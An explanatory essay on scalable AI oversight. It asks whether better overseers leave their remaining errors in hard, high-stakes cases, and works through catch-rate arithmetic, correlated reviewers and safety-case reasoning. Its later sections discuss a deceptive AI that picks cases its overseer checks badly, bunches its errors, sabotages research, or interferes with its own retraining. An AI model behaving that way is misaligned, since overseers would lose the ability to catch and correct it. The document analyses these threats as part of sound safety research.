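# Whether better oversight of AI leaves its remaining errors in the hardest and highest-stakes cases

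## The concern and the terms needed to state it

Overseeing an AI system means checking its output before someone relies on it or the developer uses it to train the system further. The overseer can be a person, another AI model, or a person working with a model. AI systems now produce more work, and more specialised work, than people can easily judge, so researchers have built tools and procedures to help overseers judge it better. Many of these increase the share of items judged correctly, which is the usual measure of success. An error that gets past the overseer is called a residual error. The concern is that a better overseer's residual errors may be mostly the hard ones, and perhaps also the most harmful ones.

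This concern can arise in code review, where one programmer reads another's proposed change to a shared codebase before it goes in. Suppose an AI writes the changes, and the reviewer has a new tool that points out nearly every off-by-one error and missing check, so far fewer bugs get through. Suppose also that one change in several hundred rests on a bad design decision. Every line does what it should and the tests pass, but the system will lose customers' data the first time two servers hold conflicting records. Because no individual line is faulty, the tool reports no problems and the reviewer approves the change.

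That case is invented, but parts of it are familiar to working programmers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but would also have introduced a fault in how everyone views their mail. The team realised this only after the change had gone in. In the survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. 40% said they now see subtly incorrect code more often, while 26% said less often. These figures are based on developers' impressions, not a count of bugs.

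*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes very small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. When the bugs were textbook ones, such as a leap-year rule that mishandles centuries, Anthropic's model Claude found all five on every run. When spotting the bug took knowledge of the field the code was written for, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. In all five runs on one function, the model raised a side issue about sorting, missed that the calculation method was wrong, and declared the code correct.

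An AI reviewer reads every internal code change at OpenAI. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer catches a large share of known high-severity issues, even when it uses a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. But the test set included only issues that humans had already identified. The concern is about flaws that no human has found, and the reviewer's catch rate (the share of errors it detects) on those is unknown.

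The mix of errors may also shift before any reviewer looks at the work. According to TechRadar's *AI is creating code faster*, the security firm Apiiro found in 2025 that syntax errors in AI-written code had dropped by 76% while architectural design flaws had risen by 153%. Apiiro has a commercial interest in such findings, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### Scalable oversight and its main forms

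Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as reliable supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Trębacz put it more simply in a talk called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, saying that people's ability to verify code should grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

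The two definitions describe different problems. An overseer may be unable to judge the work however long they look, or they may need a week and have only ten minutes. So "hard to judge" always means hard for a particular overseer with a particular amount of time. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, traces the idea of supervision as a costly, budgeted resource to this same literature.

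In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks between them. Proponents hope that a judge who cannot check a whole argument can check the one step that determines whether it is sound. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer to the judge.

AI-written critique gives the overseer a list of suspected faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4-based model called CriticGPT to read a question and an answer and attach comments to quoted passages. In one example, the code was supposed to open files only inside a safe directory, and CriticGPT flagged that it would also accept a directory with a similar name. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code.

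Decomposition splits a task that nobody can judge as a whole into parts that people can judge, then combines the verdicts on those parts into an overall verdict. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) see two problems with this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. Some parts will still require judgements on which experts disagree. The verdicts may also be wrong for the same reason, so an overseer who combines them as if they were independent will be too confident.

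Developers can also leave the supervisor weak and train a stronger model on its labels, mistakes included, hoping the model learns what the supervisor meant without copying the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues present generalisation from easier tasks as an alternative to scalable oversight. Both approaches raise the same question about which errors remain.

### How experimenters test these methods

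Someone has to know the right answers to tell whether an overseer has improved. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to meet this requirement, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a model that is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another. They then look for ways to help the less capable group use the model to reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, they might test whether people with no medical training can get sound medical advice from a language model trained on a lot of both good and bad medical writing. Doctors would take no part until the end, when they would evaluate the results.

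Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, using published answer keys in place of the experts. They hired five people for each of two tasks: MMLU, which has exam questions in specialised subjects, and QuALITY, which has questions about short stories of some 5,000 words and which participants had to answer within five minutes each. The participants could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. On each task the researchers excluded one participant who had beaten the model unaided, because the design needs overseers who lack something the model has.

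| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The help raised accuracy by 18 points on one task and 28 on the other, which is a lot for a plain chat window. These figures are aggregate accuracy, so every question counts equally, regardless of its stakes. Bowman and colleagues wanted a full research programme to establish both how often an oversight method fails and how harmful its failures are likely to be. Their experiment measured how often the method failed and how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. It could hardly have measured harm, because a wrong answer about a short story harms nobody.

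On MMLU, the four-person vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, and 81% of those answers were right. So about 16 of the 22 wrong answers were given with full confidence. A reviewer who rechecked only the less confident answers would have found the other six.

Researchers still choose test items in much the same way. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) searched more than forty candidate datasets for tasks with answer keys that were at least 90% accurate and on which a screening model scored below 70%. They wanted both people and models to make mistakes, because otherwise combining their judgements would help little. The final set had 3,957 items, ranging from fact-checking to spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. All the tasks had to bear on safety, but no criterion concerned how much damage a wrong verdict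 on an item would do. A test built on answer keys also has to leave out questions that nobody can yet answer, which may be where oversight matters most.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), whose researchers had access to Bowman and colleagues' data, calls for tests on harder problems and on cases where the judge starts out believing the wrong answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases in which one side never responded, reports its results by the seriousness of the error, which is the kind of breakdown needed to assess the concern. With an AI assistant, reviewers were 5.3 points more accurate overall and improved on both major and minor errors.

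### Three separate claims

Suppose an oversight method improves and fewer errors remain overall. The concern then consists of three claims that are easy to confuse with one another.

1. The difficulty claim: hard cases make up a larger share of the residual errors than they did before.
2. The severity claim: severe cases make up a larger share of the residual errors than they did before.
3. The harm claim: expected harm therefore falls by a smaller proportion than the number of errors, or does not fall at all.

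Difficulty here means how hard it is for a specified overseer to judge an item correctly. This can differ from how hard the item is to solve. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. Severity means how much harm an error does if it goes unnoticed. Expected harm is the number of residual errors of each kind multiplied by their severity, added up across all kinds.

Expected harm equals the number of remaining errors times their average severity, so harm falls by a smaller proportion than the error count exactly when the average severity of the remaining errors rises. Difficulty is not part of this calculation. Even if every oversight method left its remaining errors in the hardest cases, harm could still fall faster than the error count, provided the severe errors were the easy ones to catch. Concluding from the difficulty claim that harm falls more slowly than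 the error count therefore requires evidence that harder cases tend to have more severe errors.

A hard case doesn't have to be a high-stakes one. A QuALITY question is hard for a judge who has five minutes and a long story, but nothing bad happens if the judge gets it wrong. The opposite can happen with the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) mentions a file that gave an agent permission to use a certain command-line tool. One of the tool's options could be exploited by an attacker who planted text for the agent to read. An error like that is easy to make and dangerous to leave in, but a maintainer who knew the tool could see it from the file itself.

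How easy a fault is to spot still depends on the reviewer, and one that is plain to a maintainer may be nearly invisible to the model that replaces the maintainer. When Yang and colleagues ran three widely used AI reviewers on changes to such files, the reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that humans had raised. The benchmark gave no credit for problems that only the AI noticed, so it doesn't measure which kind of reviewer is better overall.

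McAleese and colleagues recorded each bug's severity and difficulty of detection separately, which few experiments do. On average, the bugs their contractors planted were harder to catch and more severe than the natural bugs in their data. This is weak evidence that severity and difficulty of detection go together, because the contractors were trying to write subtle bugs, while the natural ones were in the data because a person had already caught them. The researchers also did not test bugs that spread across many lines of a program, as design flaws often do.

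On one view, the errors that remain after checking and training tend to be both hard to catch and severe, because they are the ones reviewers are "least likely to catch", as Bowkis and colleagues put it, and in high-stakes work those can be catastrophic. On the opposing view, severe errors are easier to notice than trivial ones, so better oversight removes them first.

Neither view requires the AI to deceive anyone on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues set aside scheming, by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and still expect hard-to-catch errors. Deliberate deception would make things worse, because an AI trying to get something past its overseer would choose a case where the overseer checks badly and success is worth having. The errors that are hard to catch would then also be severe by design, and a catch rate measured on honest mistakes would be a poor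 guide to how many of them get caught. Cotra conceded that sandwiching does not address this directly, but hoped that milder forms of such deception would appear first in models too weak to do catastrophic harm, while researchers still had time to study them.

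## How checking changes the mix of errors: a worked calculation

Suppose an AI does 10,000 tasks and an overseer checks every one. Most are easy for the overseer to judge, some are of medium difficulty, and a few are hard. The calculation uses four figures for each group: the number of tasks, the AI's error rate, the overseer's catch rate, and the severity of an error that slips through. The number of tasks times the error rate gives the AI's errors. Multiplying those by the miss rate (one minus the catch rate) gives the residual errors, and multiplying the residual errors by severity gives the expected harm.

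For simplicity, this calculation assumes that someone corrects every error the overseer catches and that the overseer never objects to correct work. The figures below are invented round numbers for a world in which hard tasks are rare, error-prone, difficult to check and high-stakes.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| AI's error rate | 10% | 30% | 60% | 12.3% |
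| Errors before checking | 900 | 270 | 60 | 1,230 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 60% | 10% | 83.2% |
| Errors after checking | 45 | 108 | 54 | 207 |
| Severity of one error | 1 | 5 | 100 | |
| Expected harm before checking | 900 | 1,350 | 6,000 | 8,250 |
| Expected harm after checking | 45 | 540 | 5,400 | 5,985 |

Checking raises accuracy from 87.7% to 97.9% and reduces the number of errors by 83%, but it reduces expected harm by only 27%. Hard tasks account for 4.9% of the errors before checking and 26.1% afterwards. They also account for 90% of the remaining harm.

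More progress on the easy and medium tasks would do little to reduce harm. If the overseer caught all 153 errors remaining in those tasks, accuracy would reach 99.5% and harm would fall by 585. Catching six more errors in the hard tasks would reduce harm by 600.

### What decides whether the remaining errors are worse

The general result takes a few lines. Give each error the AI makes a severity and a miss rate. The expected number of residual errors is the sum of the miss rates. The expected harm is the sum, over all errors, of severity times miss rate. Dividing the harm by the number gives the mean severity of a residual error, which is the mean of (severity × miss rate) divided by the mean miss rate. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So:

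> mean severity of residual errors = mean severity of all errors + (covariance of severity and miss rate ÷ mean miss rate)

In the example, the AI's errors have a mean severity of 6.7 before checking. The covariance is 3.74 and the mean miss rate is 0.168, so the second term is 22.2 and the residual errors have a mean severity of 28.9. If the covariance were zero, checking would not change the mean severity, and harm would fall by the same proportion as the error count. If it were negative, harm would fall by a larger proportion than the error count.

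This formula is part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which Frank (2012) derives from scratch in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. When some types in a population leave more descendants than others, selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by mean fitness. Here the population consists of errors, the trait is severity, and an error's fitness is its chance of getting past the overseer. The full equation has another term for changes in the trait between ancestor and descendant. That term is zero here because going unnoticed doesn't change an error's severity.

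Critics have dismissed the Price equation as a tautology. Frank had already called it one, meaning that it expresses the same total in a different form, and he thinks it useful for that reason. Both views make sense here, because the formula can't show whether severe errors are harder to catch, but it does identify what someone would have to measure to find out.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) made a closely related point about debugging in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. To predict how many faults a debugging method will leave in a program, they average the method's miss rate over all faults equally. To predict how often the program will still fail, they weight each fault by how often it causes a failure. The two averages can differ widely. In the example above, the overseer misses 16.8% of errors when all errors count equally and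 72.5% when they are weighted by severity.

The same algebra settles the difficulty claim. The hard share after checking equals the hard share before, times the miss rate on hard errors, divided by the mean miss rate: 4.9% × 0.90 ÷ 0.168, or 26.1%. So the share rises whenever the overseer misses hard errors more often than errors in general. Difficulty is relative to the overseer, so that is close to true by definition. (Close, because an overseer could also respond to hard items by objecting to everything, and so make false alarms instead of misses.)

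The severity claim depends on whether errors on hard tasks do more harm than errors on easy ones, which algebra can't settle. If we keep the catch rates in the table but swap the severities, so that an error does 100 units of harm on an easy task and 1 on a hard one, the error count still falls by 83% and the share of remaining errors that are on hard tasks still rises to 26.1%. But harm now falls by 94%, from 91,410 to 5,094, because the overseer is best at catching the most harmful errors.

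Harm can also fall faster than the error count when the hard tasks are the high-stakes ones, provided the overseer does well on them. If the severities return to their original values and the catch rate on hard tasks rises to 97%, errors fall by 87% and harm by 91%. The catch rate might be that high because such serious errors are conspicuous or because the overseer spends most of the available time on hard tasks. Harm and errors fall by the same percentage when the catch rate on hard tasks is about 92%, which is still lower than the rate on easy tasks because the overseer does so poorly on medium ones.

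Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe ordinary software repair, in which people run a program until it fails, fix it, and run it again. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the early repairs improve reliability most and the faults that remain are mostly rare ones. They cite an analysis of IBM systems by Adams, who found that a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. The faults that reduce reliability most are therefore the easiest to find, but reliability here measures only how often the program fails. A fault that causes a disastrous failure once in a thousand years is as hard to find this way as one that causes a trivial failure once in a thousand years.

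### Replacing one overseer with a better one

So far we have compared checking with not checking. Most improvements in oversight replace an existing overseer with a better one, and the mix of remaining errors then depends on the proportion by which the miss rate for each type of error falls.

Suppose a new tool halves every miss rate in the table. Catch rates rise to 97.5%, 80% and 55%, residual errors and harm both halve, and hard cases still make up 26.1% of the remaining errors. But this requires the catch rate to rise by 45 percentage points on hard tasks and only 2.5 on easy ones. If the tool instead added 2.5 points everywhere, errors would fall by 15% and harm by only 3%. A method that helps equally on all kinds of task, measured in percentage points as researchers usually report such gains, would therefore shift the remaining errors towards the hard end.

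A tool could also shift the mix the other way. If it raised the catch rate only on hard tasks, hard cases would make up a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if the overseer still missed them more often than other errors. The difficulty claim therefore follows almost automatically when an overseer is compared with no overseer, but when the comparison is with an earlier, weaker overseer, it depends on which tasks the improvement affected.

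### A larger share of a smaller number

In the table, checking reduces the number of hard errors from 60 to 54, even though their share of all errors rises from 4.9% to 26.1%. If the overseer only removes errors and the tasks are held fixed, checking cannot increase the number of errors of any kind or the expected harm.

Harm can still rise if people respond to the better accuracy by giving the AI harder work. Suppose they hand over 500 hard tasks instead of 100, and cut the easy ones to 8,600 to keep the total at 10,000. The AI and the overseer are as good at each kind of task as before. After checking, 421 errors remain and accuracy is 95.8%, still above the 87.7% at the start. But expected harm is about 27,600, more than three times what it was when nobody checked anything.

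Far fewer than 400 extra hard tasks would cancel the benefit. Replacing 42 easy tasks with hard ones brings expected harm back to its level before checking, while accuracy falls only from 97.9% to 97.7%. Someone watching the accuracy figure would probably take that drop for noise.

The overseer still helps with the harder workload, which would do about 32,200 in harm if nobody checked it. People may already have been doing those 400 hard tasks, though, and the "before" figure leaves out their mistakes. If they got 20% of the tasks wrong, with nobody checking, that would add 8,000 in harm to that figure. Delegation makes things worse overall only if whoever did the work before left errors in fewer than 54% of the hard tasks, which is the rate for the AI and the overseer together. That seems likely with these numbers, but it might not be with a better AI. The calculation also leaves out the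 value of getting more hard work done.

People may delegate harder work as their trust in an AI grows. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. They tended to start by delegating easily checked or low-stakes work, such as throwaway research code, and many then moved on to more complex tasks. One compared this to using Google Maps at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Over six months, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of usage of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

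This is decent evidence that delegation moves towards harder work, at least at one AI company in 2025, but much weaker evidence that better oversight is the reason. The engineers said they delegated harder work as the models improved, and many said they still checked the AI's work closely when the stakes were high. More than half thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The calculation supports the practice of those who still keep the riskiest tasks for themselves.

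### Adding a second overseer

A natural response to a 17% miss rate is to add a second overseer. If the second overseer also misses 17% of errors, and the two miss errors independently, about 2.8% of errors should get past both. In the example, 35 of the 1,230 errors would remain.

But suppose the second overseer has the same weaknesses as the first, missing 5% of easy errors, 40% of medium ones and 90% of hard ones. If the two still catch or miss each error independently, both miss 0.25% of easy errors, 16% of medium ones and 81% of hard ones. Together they miss 7.6% of all the AI's errors, so 94 errors remain, and 52% of those are hard.

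The chance that two overseers with the same weaknesses both miss a randomly chosen error equals the square of the mean miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors, which here is 0.028 + 0.048. If some errors are harder to catch than others, the variance is above zero, and the two overseers miss more errors together than they would if their misses were independent. An error that the first overseer has missed is probably a hard one, so the second overseer's chance of missing it rises from 17% to 45%.

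Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for computer programs. Engineers hoped to make flight-control software safer by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that each input has its own probability of making a randomly chosen version fail, which later writers call the difficulty function. They showed that even if the teams never communicate, the versions fail independently only if that probability is the same for practically every input.

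Their illustration uses two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin influences the other.

The discrepancy is tiny with coins but can be large with reliable software. Eckhardt and Lee imagined versions that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, with a small fraction of inputs much harder than the rest. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the voting system's failure rate below one in a billion. With the harder inputs, it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee made up this distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one. Knight and Leveson supplied some evidence a year later by running 27 separately written versions on a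 million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, according to a 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

The result is less discouraging when the overseers have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The covariance between the two functions then replaces the variance. If the cases that are hard for one method are fairly easy for the other, the covariance can be negative, and the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

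That has happened with people checking code, as Littlewood and colleagues showed using an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway-signalling programs. The analysis included 27 students who had learned to check code by reading it and 36 who had learned to test it by running it. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one of the faults. The individual miss rates imply that two readers would together miss 25.3% of that program's faults and two testers 32.9%. A reader and a tester would together miss 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if their misses were independent. On the first program the covariance was slightly positive, but a mixed pair would still miss fewer faults than two readers or two testers. These are calculations for hypothetical pairs, based on students and planted faults, but few studies have data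 this detailed.

The difference can be large in the worked example too. A second overseer who catches 82% of easy errors, 90% of medium ones and 70% of hard ones has an overall catch rate of 83.2%, the same as the first overseer's. The table compares the two choices of partner and a panel of three, which is discussed in the next paragraphs.

| Who checks | Errors left | Accuracy | Hard errors left | Expected harm |
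| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One overseer | 207 | 97.9% | 54 | 5,985 |
| Two with the same weaknesses | 94 | 99.1% | 49 | 5,078 |
| Two with different weaknesses | 35 | 99.6% | 16 | 1,682 |
| Three with the same weaknesses, majority vote | 160 | 98.4% | 58 | 6,314 |

The two overseers have the same overall catch rate, but one leaves three times as much harm as the other, so a test that reported only that rate would not reveal the difference.

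The last row follows from another of Eckhardt and Lee's results. On any input that more than half the versions get wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. Suppose three overseers with the same weaknesses check each item, and someone corrects it only if at least two of them object. A team might well adopt this rule to avoid acting on one overseer's mistaken objection. The rule works very well on easy errors. But each overseer has only a 10% chance of noticing a hard error, so anyone who notices one is usually outvoted. Compared with a single overseer, the panel increases both accuracy and expected harm, even though the AI does exactly the same tasks. The panel still leaves slightly fewer hard errors than the 60 there would be with no checking.

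This arithmetic is important for AI safety because developers increasingly plan to rely on several imperfect safeguards at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai also compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many ways of failing are common to several of them. Their comparison is theoretical, and measuring how often different AI overseers make the same mistakes requires experiments.

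### What the calculation leaves out

Fixed catch rates are probably the least realistic assumption. A tool that deals with the easy errors may let the overseer spend longer on the hard ones, which would fit the shift in reviewing that Newman and colleagues found. If that raised the catch rate on hard tasks from 10% to 40%, expected harm would fall to 4,185. But the catch rate could also fall if an overseer who rarely finds errors stops looking carefully.

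Three kinds of task are also too few. Some hard errors are harder than others, and treating them all alike hides part of the variation that makes a second overseer help less than expected. In the railway data, Littlewood and colleagues estimated that two readers would miss 20.7% when they sorted the faults into two classes and used the average for each, but 24.4% when they used the figures for each fault. The 7.6% in the worked example is probably too optimistic for the same reason.

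Real overseers raise false alarms. The AI gets 8,770 tasks right before checking. If the overseer wrongly objected to 2% of them, and each objection led someone to replace a right answer with a wrong one, that would add about 175 errors to the 207 that remain. Nearly all the new errors would be on easy tasks, so harm would rise by only about 5%. Judging the overseer by accuracy would then make it look much worse than it is. Corrections can go wrong too. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues note that most models of software repair assume that fixes work, although there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do.

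Finally, the table holds the AI's error rates fixed. In practice, developers often train the AI on an overseer's verdicts, which changes those rates. The AI may get better at hard tasks, or its errors may shift toward those the overseer misses.

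## Whether a low error rate is enough when single errors can be catastrophic

Developers who train an AI on an overseer's verdicts can keep doing so after release. When the overseer catches a mistake, the developer adds the case to the training data, and the AI should make that mistake less often. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that this is good enough if a small number of decisions can't do serious damage before the next round of training, which he called the low-stakes setting.

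### When average performance is enough

Christiano's definition uses three quantities. The first, ρ (rho), is the most that any single decision can cost, assuming the AI behaves well afterwards. The delay before retraining, k, is counted in decisions: when the AI makes a decision, the developer has already trained it on everything up to k decisions earlier. T is the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that does what its developers want, to roughly

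> ρ × k × √T

Learning theorists call this kind of loss regret. Suppose no decision can lose more than 1 unit and k is 10. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is 1,000 units over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is 10,000 units, or 0.01 per decision. The AI keeps making mistakes, but the average loss shrinks towards zero, so people only need to track average performance. The AI may do badly on unfamiliar cases for a while, but the developer retrains it on those cases, and nobody has to predict them. The bound is only useful if ρ × k, the damage the AI could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

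Mathematicians have proved bounds like this for simple learning problems but not for neural networks. Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks, on heuristic grounds.

The bound also assumes the training signal is correct. If the overseer scores a harmful action as good, retraining teaches the AI to repeat it. Christiano accepted that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong if AI systems made it worse in thousands of small steps that people couldn't understand.

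Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, allow for such errors by adding a second term:

> ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

Here ε′ (epsilon prime) is the share of cases the AI still gets wrong after successful training. If that share is 0.1%, then over 10,000 decisions the new term adds only 10 units to the original term's 1,000. But the new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the original term grows with the square root of that number. At 100 million decisions they are equal, at 100,000 units each, and after that the new term is larger. Retraining on the same verdicts doesn't shrink the new term.

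The new term counts every residual error as a loss of ρ, the most that a single error can cause. The total loss therefore stays within the bound even if the errors that get past the overseer are the severe ones. In a low-stakes setting, it matters less whether the remaining errors are the worst ones, because even those do little harm.

### When one decision can do irreversible damage

If a single decision can lose a million units instead of one, the same formula allows a loss of a billion units over 10,000 decisions, which isn't reassuring. Retraining doesn't help either, since a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

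Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes mistakes are recoverable. They score each decision by its chance of avoiding catastrophe and multiply the scores instead of adding them. For example, if the number of mistakes an AI makes is the square root of the number of decisions, it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in a million, so its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 63% to more than 99.99%.

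Trial and error can't solve the problem when a single error can be catastrophic. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the AI can't tell which is which without trying one.

Both papers therefore let the AI ask a mentor, who shows it what to do before it acts. Even then, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case an AI must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the AI's total extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks for help.

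That result is encouraging for an AI with a competent mentor. But it compares the AI with the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor can't recognise a catastrophic action either. The assumption about similar situations is also least plausible when a dangerous case closely resembles a safe one, and an overseer is likely to miss those cases.

Engineers in other fields set numerical targets for catastrophic failures. In aerospace, the target is a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that alignment researchers could work to a similar number: they have no data on base rates, the systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways the systems might fail.

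### A safety case that counts bad actions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked data or a misleading experiment.

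The developer trains the agent through debate and continues the training while the agent works. To conclude that the agent is safe, the developer must defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
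4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1%, so it makes 10 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of making at least Z errors is 99.995% when Z is 1 and about one in four million when Z is 30. Whether the error rate is low enough therefore depends on how much damage one action can do.

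The second figure is sensitive to the error rate. If the true rate is 0.2%, the chance of 30 or more errors rises to about 2%, and at 0.3% it is just over half. The datacentre's resets matter because they stop errors from accumulating across runs. Without them, three runs at 0.1% would also bring the chance to just over half.

Whether errors are independent matters even more. An average of 10 errors per run is compatible with 30 errors in every third run and none in the others. Without independence, the average guarantees only that at most a third of runs have 30 or more errors. An AI that was trying to do harm would have good reason to bunch its errors and to choose ones that work together. A low average over many cases doesn't establish a hard limit on each run. If 0.1% were such a limit, 30 errors in a run would be impossible however the AI placed them.

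Counting errors also misses harm that no single action reveals. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, points out that a model could answer every query reasonably while steering researchers away from a promising direction, or could gradually make a codebase easier to attack. A judge who looked at each answer separately might find no errors.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques are enough to turn their sketch into a strong safety argument. In the comments on the version UK AISI posted online, one author called the fourth claim the weakest part, partly because the AI might persuade people to abandon the restrictions or interfere with its own retraining. Another commenter doubted the first claim, which requires evidence that the AI isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. The commenter thought getting this evidence in every case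 would be nearly as hard as solving alignment.

### Whether severe errors are easier to notice

The paper contains two quite different views of the remaining errors. In defending the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues worry most about an AI that produces harmful output exactly where the human judges can't catch it. They have no good way to tell where the judges fail, so they assume that every remaining error does as much damage as a competent adversary could cause.

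Later, when they discuss high-stakes uses, they say it "seems plausible that human error is anticorrelated with the severity of error". On this view, people rarely miss the worst errors, so the errors that remain are inconsequential. A footnote mentions an alternative safety argument based on this idea. But they offer no data for it, and they say they are far from confident in their ideas for high-stakes uses.

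The pessimistic and optimistic assumptions do not strictly contradict each other. An argument that has to work against a hostile AI needs the pessimistic one, while the optimistic one is a guess about what would usually happen. But a developer who relied on that guess would accept far more risk, so it matters how much would have to be true for the guess to be right.

Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions and makes 1,000 ordinary errors, each doing 1 unit of harm, and 10 severe errors, each doing 1,000 units. The overseer misses 10% of the ordinary errors. The table compares a world where severe errors are easy to spot with one where they are hard to spot.

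| | Severe errors conspicuous | Severe errors subtle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate on severe errors | 1% | 50% |
| Expected errors remaining | 100.1 | 105 |
| Share of actions still wrong | 1.00% | 1.05% |
| Expected harm remaining, out of 11,000 | 200 | 5,100 |
| Chance that at least one severe error remains | 9.6% | 99.9% |

An experimenter would struggle to tell these worlds apart by their error rates, even though one has 25 times as much remaining harm as the other.

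Oversight works much better when severe errors are conspicuous, but those errors still account for half the remaining harm, and there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one gets through. A severe error here is a thousand times worse than an ordinary one, so the overseer would have to miss it a thousand times less often than an ordinary error for the two to add the same expected harm. This would require a miss rate of 0.01% for severe errors, rather than 1%. The optimistic view therefore needs the miss rate to fall at least as fast as severity rises, which is a stronger condition than a negative correlation between the two.

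Oversight could catch catastrophic errors where the harm is visible in the action itself. An overseer who sees an agent about to delete a company's backups doesn't need much expertise to object. Harm that takes many steps also gives the overseer many chances to notice. If an attack needs 30 actions and each independently has a 10% chance of attracting attention, the overseer will notice at least one of them about 96% of the time.

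The optimistic view that most severe errors are easy to catch looks reasonable for visibly destructive actions and honest mistakes, but weak for research sabotage, the case that Buhl and colleagues built their argument around. A false finding that some training method makes AI systems safe can read just like a true one. The harm it does depends on who relies on it later, so a high-stakes false finding need not look any different from a low-stakes one. Even if most severe errors are easy to catch, a deceptive AI would look for the exceptions.

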